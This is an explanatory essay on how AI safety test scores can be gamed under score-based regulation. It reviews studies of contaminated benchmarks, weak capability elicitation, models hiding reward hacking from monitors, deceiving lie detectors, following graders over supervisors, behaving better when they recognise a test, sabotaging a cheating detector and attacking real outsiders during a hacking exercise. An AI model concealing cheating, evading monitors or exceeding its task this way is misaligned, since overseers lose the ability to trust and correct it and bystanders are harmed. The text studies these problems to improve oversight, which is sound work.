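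Scores on many safety tests correlated closely with general capability. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment, had a rank correlation of 79% with capability, and Chatbot Arena had 62%. These "alignment" scores were about as close to capability as capability tests were to one another, which had an average correlation of 67.5%. MT-Bench was just as closely related to the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

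If a regulator based a charge on such a test, a developer could reduce its bill by training a larger model. Some of the improvement in safety might be real, since more capable models have fewer accidents. But the charge would fall even though criminals can also do more harm with more capable models.

Some newer safety tests measure something more distinct from capability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared eight models that operate a phone. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5, each completed about 53% of ordinary tasks. When they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose a safe one 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%. Across all eight models, the correlation between capability and safe choices was only 0.24. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer clearly could not have gotten a good score on this test through capability alone.

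The scoring formula can matter as much as the test. R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that accuracy across both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The official R-Judge score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

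2*π* / (1 + *π*)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labeled every record unsafe without reading it would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. The developers of those five could have raised their scores by making their models do this.

Wang and colleagues also found that 18 models ranked differently on three agent-safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out, and the worst score for recognising safe records on R-Judge. It was one of the least capable models, which may partly explain why it completed so few harmful tasks. A developer that could choose its own test could therefore probably find one on which its model scored well.

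Newer models do not always behave better than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four, including an increase of 22.8 percentage points for Grok.

### Public tests and new versions of them

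A held-out test is one that the developer has not seen or used to train a model or choose between versions of it. If a model does much better on a public test than on a similar held-out one, part of its public score probably comes from familiarity with the test.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the prompts in a public safety test from 2024 and tested 14 models on both versions. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reworded the harmful requests in two widely used public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, while keeping their intent. Two other studies tested filters, which are separate programs that screen requests for a larger model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 public prompts with results on 145 written for the study. *GuardNet* (2026), which proposes its own filter,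 tested an existing one on 200 unseen prompts.

| Model or filter | Measure | Public test | New or reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models, average | Safety score out of 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2 | Safety score out of 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Safety score out of 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Ten models, AdvBench | Share of attacks that succeeded | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| Ten models, HarmBench | Share of attacks that succeeded | 10.6% | 79.1% |
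| Qwen3Guard-8B filter | Prompts classified correctly | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| protectai-v2 filter | F1 score (1 is perfect) | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The largest gap for full models, on AdvBench, is not the best evidence of familiarity, because Golchin and Wetter's rewording also gets around safeguards, and part of the gap therefore measures the strength of the attack. The gap also shows how much the models relied on alarming words to recognise a harmful request. AdvBench was easy to tune models to in any case, since more than a tenth of its 520 requests have an almost exact copy elsewhere in the set.

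The AIR-BENCH comparison is more useful because every model faced the same new prompts. Those prompts were meant to be harder, and half added an appeal to authority, so a small drop for every model would mean little. But scores changed by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.90 to 0.91, while Kimi K2 fell from fourth place to ninth. Under the earlier example's flat fee of $500 million for a score below 70 out of 100, Kimi K2's developer would have owed nothing on the public prompts and the full amount on the new ones. Familiarity with the public prompts is a likely reason, although some models may be easier to sway with an appeal to authority.

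GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets. Their companies' filters had blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so the scores don't measure how the models themselves would have answered. This matters little for customers who can reach the models only through the filters, but it would matter a great deal if someone stole a model and ran it without them.

None of these studies can show whether a developer deliberately trained on public prompts. A company could pick up the prompts by accident while collecting training data from the internet, or use them in good faith to teach a model to refuse, and the score would mislead the regulator in either case.

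### Trying less hard on capability tests

A low score on a capability test makes a model look safe, so a developer can look safer by testing its model badly. Testers call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation". It includes giving the model better tools, more computing time or more attempts, and sometimes extra training on the kind of task in the test.

This work has a large effect on results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and let them resubmit answers, but still describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing could achieve.

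The number of attempts a tester allows can by itself decide which regulatory tier a model falls into. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network on 10% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator that put any model scoring above 50% in the highest tier would put this model there if the test allowed ten attempts, but not if it allowed only one.

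Most gaming costs a developer something, but weak elicitation saves money on both testing and regulation. The $20 billion developer would save about $200 million a year in regulatory costs by moving down a tier, and it could do that by cancelling the last few weeks of testing, without falsifying anything. A bank does something similar when it estimates volatility from the calmest years it can justify using.

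There is little public evidence that developers have done this on purpose. They have had good reason not to, since a strong result on a coding or hacking test is also an advertisement, but a charge would work against that. Some companies have also promised to test thoroughly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to match the resources that likely attackers would have, using extra training and teams of cooperating models. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75%, partly because it did not specify how much computing the developer would use. A score-based charge would give the developer a financial reason to keep that amount small.

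Outsiders would struggle to notice such tuning. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single safety testing protocol that all the leading developers applied consistently. Companies allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges, so a low score in one company's report may reflect a weaker model or a weaker test.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi

The Chinese developer Moonshot reduced a dangerous capability by changing the model itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both before releasing the model in October 2026, but kept the general coding tasks.

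Moonshot then measured the effect by giving two versions of the model the same test. Each task gave the model the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw and three attempts to make the software run code the model chose. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The gain in safety was modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the new model was far better at hacking even after the cuts, and a charge based on the score would have gone up. Independent tests by the UK institute AISI support this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found the released model about as good at attacking three simulated networks as a leading Anthropic model from June. AISI would also have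 needed the version with the security material to check the 9.5-point reduction.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Kimi would have beaten that score without the cuts but fell short of it with them. That may be a coincidence, but a developer trying to stay just under a threshold would do the same. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release, almost certainly too late to influence the training.

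If money had depended on this score, Moonshot could have lowered it more easily by changing the test's rules. Allowing one attempt per task instead of three would have given the released model a score between 43% and 81%, depending on how much the tasks varied in difficulty (and assuming independent attempts). At the low end, this change would have lowered the score by 38 points, four times as much as the retraining did.

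### Bad results and delayed releases

Other developers have published results that made their models look more dangerous. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than earlier Gemini models at helping with cyberattacks, though below the level that Google's safety framework treats as critical. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. More testing improves measurement, and safeguards change what users can get from the model, but neither removes the underlying skill, which is what Moonshot tried to do.

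In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its researchers also trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker who downloaded it might achieve. This was the opposite of weak elicitation. OpenAI published the results when it released the model in August. It is less clear whether the delay made the model safer.

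These cases are hard to generalise from, because outsiders see only the bad results that companies let them see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessors' work when it uses non-public information. Google and OpenAI also faced no formula that raised their costs for a worse score. The German banks, too, were candid where their estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

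## Does training against a safety test make a model safer?

A developer can keep training an AI model until it scores better on a safety test, whereas a bank's assessment of a loan does not change the loan. That training might make the model safer everywhere, or only in situations that resemble the test.

### How a charge would reach the model

Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a regulatory charge depends on how often a developer's agents take actions that their users have not permitted. The developer's safety team would probably build practice tasks that tempt the model to take such actions, and lower its reward whenever a monitor detected one. The team could do this in good faith, without seeing the regulator's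 questions.

A developer can also use the score to help choose which version of a model to release. This shapes the model's behaviour less than training on the score does. A team that picks the best of ten versions can end up with one that hides bad behaviour only if one of the ten already does, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide it.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, the evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2026) treats both processes as forms of selection. In an earlier experiment, a researcher eliminated digital organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents had. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it ran. Hochberg asks when a penalty for cheating would have a similar effect on an AI model.

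### When a penalty favours hidden cheating

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, and some tasks are impossible to complete honestly. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or give up. Honest work subtracts 0.05 from its payoff, open cheating subtracts 0.01, and concealed cheating subtracts 0.03. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. The developer then introduces a penalty that takes away the agent's reward whenever the monitor catches it.

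| What the agent does | Average payoff before the penalty | Average payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gives up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Cheats and conceals it | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Without the penalty, open cheating pays best on every task. With it, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating whenever

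*d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> > *c*

Here *d*<sub>O</sub> and *d*<sub>K</sub> are the monitor's chances of catching open and concealed cheating, and *c* is the loss from concealment. In the example, concealment reduces the chance of getting caught by 0.8, and the loss is only 0.02.

When the agent knows it can solve a task, the penalty deters concealed cheating, because honest work earns a reward of 0.95 and concealed cheating earns 0.87. On an impossible task, the alternative to concealed cheating is giving up, which earns nothing. If the agent is unsure which kind of task it has, concealed cheating becomes the better choice once the agent puts the chance that the task is impossible above about 8%. At 10%, for example, honest work earns 0.855 on average, slightly less than concealed cheating.

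In Hochberg's simulation, 30% of tasks are impossible. By the time the penalty has taken full effect, the share of all tasks on which the monitor flags cheating has fallen from 29% to 3%, but the share on which the agent actually cheats has fallen only from about a third to 30%. A charge proportional to the flagged share would therefore fall by 90% while cheating fell by about a tenth.

A better monitor would help, but it would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating to make giving up the more attractive option. If each monitor caught 10% independently of the others, the developer would need 34 of them. In practice, monitors probably share blind spots, and adding more monitors can't fix that. A larger penalty could also work in principle. In the example, the developer would have to withhold the reward and also fine the agent more than 8.7 times that amount, or 17.4 times if the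 monitor also flagged 5% of honest attempts.

These numbers are illustrative, and Hochberg says that nobody has tested whether the conditions apply to training real language models. Concealment may also spread slowly if it is rare at first. In one set of simulations where it began at 0.1%, it had not taken over in seven of 20 runs after 20,000 training updates. A developer that trained briefly against a monitor might therefore get a real improvement and stop before concealment became common.

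Hochberg's focus on impossible tasks fits the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were working on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board. Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done, but Hochberg does not claim that training against a monitor had taught them to do so.

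### Taking away the reward, or paying for honesty

Hochberg finds that two other responses need not favour concealment. The first is to repair the flaw that rewarded cheating. For example, if a coding agent can earn its reward by tampering with the tests of its code, the developer can make those tests impossible to edit. The agent then has nothing to gain by hiding its cheating, because cheating earns no reward whether or not the monitor detects it. But developers mostly repair the flaws they know about, so cheating that their monitors miss can remain.

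The second response is to keep the penalty but also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, this reward must exceed the 0.87 that concealed cheating earns. Suppose it is 1, and the developer checks 20% of reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. Calling a solvable task impossible then earns 0.80 on average, less than honest work. Concealed cheating remains the best choice only when the agent estimates that the chance of a task being impossible is between 8% and 35%.

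Checking 14% of reports closes that gap, but the agent then gives up on every task it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being impossible, including some that are solvable. The developer also can't use its monitor's flags to calculate the right share of reports to check, because that share depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

The timing of the reward for honest reports also matters. In simulations with a single neural network, when the developer introduced the reward and the penalty together, the network was still concealing its cheating after 8,000 updates in 50 of 100 runs. When the developer introduced the reward first, the network ended up reporting honestly in 98 of 100 runs.

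A safety test could give a model credit for admitting that it failed or for stopping to ask for permission. Developers have less reason to train for these behaviors if a test counts only completed tasks and detected violations.

### Comparing two monitors

If a monitor flags less cheating after a penalty, the penalty may have removed the cheating or hidden it. To tell which, Hochberg proposes running a second monitor that the developer hasn't used for training or for choosing between versions. In the example, the second monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating. After the penalty, it flags 18% of tasks, while the training monitor flags 3%. If the cheating had stopped, both would flag almost nothing.

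An auditor would need only 52 randomly chosen tasks for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the second monitor caught 30% of concealed cheating instead of 60%, the auditor would need 189.

The comparison depends on careful calibration. If the second monitor raises more false alarms, or is better at catching open cheating, the two will disagree even when no cheating is hidden. Agreement is also weak evidence of safety, because behaviour that evades the first monitor may evade the second, and a model that detects when it is being checked could evade both.

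### Low scores in 266 training runs

Hochberg then looked for misleadingly low scores in data from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues rewarded coding models for passing one visible test and withheld other tests. During training, they also penalised each model according to a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Hochberg measured the gap between how often each model passed the visible test and how often it passed all the tests. A large gap means much of the model's code only looked correct.

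Of the 266 models in the main analysis, 119 had a probe score of at most 0.1. A developer might have accepted these models because of their low scores, but 75 of them (63%) had a gap of more than 10 percentage points, compared with 56% of all 266 models. Choosing models by their low scores would therefore have been slightly worse than choosing at random, partly because the 0.1 cut-off excluded many models that training had kept closest to the original, all of which had small gaps.

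Hochberg then had the original, untrained model process the text that each trained model had written, and applied the same probe to the original model's internal activity. This second check rejected 52 of the 119 models, including 42 with gaps above 10 points. But of the 67 that passed both checks, 33 had gaps above 10 points. Using two checks therefore caught some bad models that a single score would have missed, but it could not replace testing the code.

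Even so, stronger penalties went with better behaviour.

| Strength of the penalty | Models | Share with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

These runs show that a low score can be misleading, but not that penalties make behaviour worse. They also don't directly test Hochberg's mathematical model. Taufeeque and colleagues penalised the models throughout training rather than in response to a failure, and a gap can come from honest mistakes as well as cheating. The main analysis also covers only two fairly small base models.

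### Penalising what a monitor sees

In the best-known experiment on this question, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on coding tasks. They had a second model read this thinking and penalized the first whenever the second flagged cheating. According to Hochberg, limited training of this kind made the model more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

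OpenAI concluded from this work that developers should not put strong training pressure on a model's visible reasoning (quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*). The reasoning had been useful to monitors partly because nobody had trained the model to make it look good. A charge based on that reasoning would give developers a financial reason to train the model to make it look good.

The monitor's accuracy also matters. In a 2025 study, Cundy and Gleave penalised language models for answers that a lie detector flagged. With a less accurate detector, the models learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85% of their responses. They answered honestly when the detector was more accurate, or when there were stronger limits on how far training could move them from the original model.

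Hochberg compares nine published experiments in which a system was under pressure to avoid being caught misbehaving. In three, the only reported result was that the misbehaviour became harder to detect. The other six compare training methods, and in each, at least one method reduced the misbehaviour or made it harder to hide. Researchers designed many of these experiments to look for evasion, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would.

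### Models that follow the grader

A model can also score well without hiding anything, by doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell this model from one that follows the developer's intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

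Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. If the model followed only the leadership's preferences, the first copy would keep its promise more often than the second.

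They tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model looked very honest when it believed honesty earned the reward, and very dishonest when it believed the opposite. The researchers also found a growing preference for the grader over users and developers across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. In a separate experiment, they compared an open OpenAI model with a version trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

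These results come from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so they don't measure how its released models behave. The researchers also warn that models sometimes recognise this kind of experiment as a test and give the answer the evaluator seems to want.

A regulator that ties a charge to test scores risks making its test a clear guide to what graders reward. The $20 billion developer might then produce a model that follows the regulator's rules closely wherever it predicts a grader is present. Elsewhere, the model's behaviour would depend on what it predicted would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues argue that more training on similar tests may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as one whose goal is to behave well.

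### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It can change a score even if training hasn't changed how the model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of tasks, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 10% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If a new version detects 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2%, although customers would see no improvement.

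*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes one of the most encouraging training experiments. Apollo and OpenAI looked for signs that models covertly pursued goals their developers did not intend, then tried to stop this by training them to reason about written rules before acting. The training significantly reduced covert behaviour without eliminating it, but the result is complicated by the fact that the models were also becoming better at recognising the tests.

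According to Longterm Wiki, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while the rate at which it showed awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both measures cover the same tests, the 2.2-point rise in awareness could explain at most about a sixth of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so awareness could explain more of the fall than that.

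Longterm Wiki also describes an experiment in which researchers tried to switch off test awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing some of the internal activity linked to recognising tests. The share of cases in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, but most of it did not.

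### Attacks in AISI's simulations

In July 2026, the UK institute AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into the software of someone uninvolved in the exercise.

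In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case for AISI in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. As they added more, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every run. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

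A question-based safety test would therefore have credited these models for judgments they did not act on. If a charge depended on such a test, the developer could lower the charge by training the model to give better answers, without changing what the model did during a long task.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model might attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for the other runs, the main reason for stopping that appeared in its reasoning.

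| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
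| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A rule based on the middle column would put the same charge on GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. But GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it had hit obstacles or predicted that it would, so its score could get worse if an attack became easier.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, which looks like the result a charge should encourage. But they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

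We can't tell from the newer models' reasons for stopping whether they respected the limits of their task, because a model that had recognised the test might give the same reasons.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought no real person was at risk. So a regulator could not correct for awareness by adding the same number of points to every model's rate of misbehaviour.

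### Training that changed behaviour outside the test

Some experiments have produced better behaviour in situations that the training did not cover. Researchers at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In 12% of attempts at one test, a model tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. According to Hochberg, the researchers prevented both the cheating and the wider misalignment when they used a classifier to penalise cheating during training. Hochberg's model predicts that a penalty should work best when cheating is blatant and easy to detect, as it was here.

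After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models that had already learned to cheat behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools. A regulator that tested only conversations would have missed the misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misalignment with an open model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model learned to cheat and then behaved worse on unrelated tests of misalignment. Repairing the flaws that made cheating possible reduced the problem, in line with Hochberg's case for removing the reward. It also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, an approach known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on the coding problems, but its misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had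 never learned to cheat. (Another group found no measurable benefit from this approach with the models it tested.)

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers reflected this view even under hostile questioning. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment score, compared with 0.25–0.36 for the other model. A model can therefore pass tests of its beliefs and still become more misaligned in later training.

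The most useful sign of real improvement would be better behaviour in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI has tried to estimate this before release by using a new model to replay past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that signs of evaluation awareness in these replays were much closer to those in real use than signs in traditional tests were. A post on the same work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, covers kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It works less well for agents because researchers must also simulate the files, websites and other tools an agent would use.

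Developers can also use failures during use to improve both the tests and the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added more monitoring before restoring limited access. A charge should encourage this kind of safety work. But because OpenAI added several safeguards at once, better results afterwards would not show how much the training alone had achieved.

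### Leaving the reward unchanged when a monitor finds misbehaviour

OpenAI has a rule intended to stop training from teaching models to evade its monitors. When its misalignment monitors flag a model's attempt at a task during reinforcement learning, the attempt keeps its reward and stays in the training data, according to Hochberg. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) discusses this as part of the aim of monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". If a flag never affects the reward, the model gains nothing in training by avoiding one.

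The drawback of keeping a monitor out of training is that training can continue to reward behaviour the company knows is bad. OpenAI can still repair the task that rewarded the behaviour. It is also expanding the separate graders that score completed tasks, so that they assess how the model did the work and reward it for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. Hochberg points out that if these graders also lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect, they create the kind of penalty described in the mathematical model. So OpenAI has kept some of its monitors out of training, but it has not stopped penalising bad behaviour altogether.

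A score-based charge could make even this limited separation expensive. Suppose a regulator based the charge on how often the misalignment monitors raised a flag, and the $20 billion developer could cut its reserve by three percentage points by training against them. At $20 million a point, keeping the monitors out of training would cost it $60 million a year. The developer would have a reason to train against them, and the monitors might then become less reliable just as the regulator began to depend on them.

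## Can a safety test be made costly to game?

A safety test is easy to game when the developer picks its own examiner, has seen the questions and has little to lose if caught. A regulator could change each of these conditions, and other industries have tried most of these changes.

### Who picks and pays the examiner

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the factories most likely to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which measures what leaves their chimneys and drains. Until recently, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state pollution board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably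 not taking all the readings.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the board's help, in an experiment covering 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

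Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. Repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new arrangement cut that figure by about 80%. The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported compliance less often under the new one.

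Six months after the last audit, plants in the new group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest measurement changed their behaviour because they were likely to face a serious penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

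The experiment doesn't show which part of the package mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any say in who audits whom.

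An AI regulator could copy all of this, but its problem would be slightly different. In Gujarat the auditors were misreporting the readings. Repeating a test would expose an AI auditor who invented or softened a result, but if the developer had tuned its model to the questions, the model would get the same inflated score again, so the second examiner would need different questions. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on the day, which is one reason the surprise visits were useful. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model properly.

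### Licensed private verifiers

American lawmakers have mostly settled on private verifiers licensed by the government. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would require every large developer to retain at least one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license and oversee them (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors have since introduced the audit provisions as a separate House bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

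The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains why supporters of private verification don't simply have CAISI run the tests. It argues that adequate tests do not exist yet and that private bodies could develop them faster. Verifiers would report at least twice a year, and if one found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it.

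Hiring a verifier is voluntary under California's version, Senate Bill 813. The law, signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. That gives developers some reason to get one. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The Virginia General Assembly has only passed an act ordering a study of the idea.

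The developer hires its own verifier in Illinois, in California and under the federal draft, an arrangement Gujarat abandoned. California's criteria would let the verifier accept a market-rate fee from the developer, but not a fee that depends on the result. That stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. If a verifier earns $5 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years, a harsh report puts $25 million at risk even though this year's fee is safe. Losing its licence would cost the verifier more, but Gujarat's auditors faced that threat too.

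Illinois also lets the developer redact its audit report for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. A regulator would need that right to base a charge on an audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look well beyond the score by choosing their own measures, interviewing staff, and examining the model's internals and training records. This is the most direct way to catch a developer that trained its model on imitations of the test or submitted the best of many versions, since both leave traces in the records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much auditors can establish for themselves. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and that neither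 of the top two levels is feasible yet.

They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and say that alternatives to developers paying their auditors need urgent study. Several contributors work for organisations that audit or insure AI companies, so they have a stake in this market as well as experience of it.

An alternative, paying auditors for each problem they find, may backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding how careful to be. Suppose better tools cost an auditor an extra $1 million, and it earns $3 million for catching unsafe behaviour. A company that sees its auditor has the better tools behaves safely, so the auditor catches nothing and loses the $1 million it spent on them. Auditors therefore stop buying the tools.

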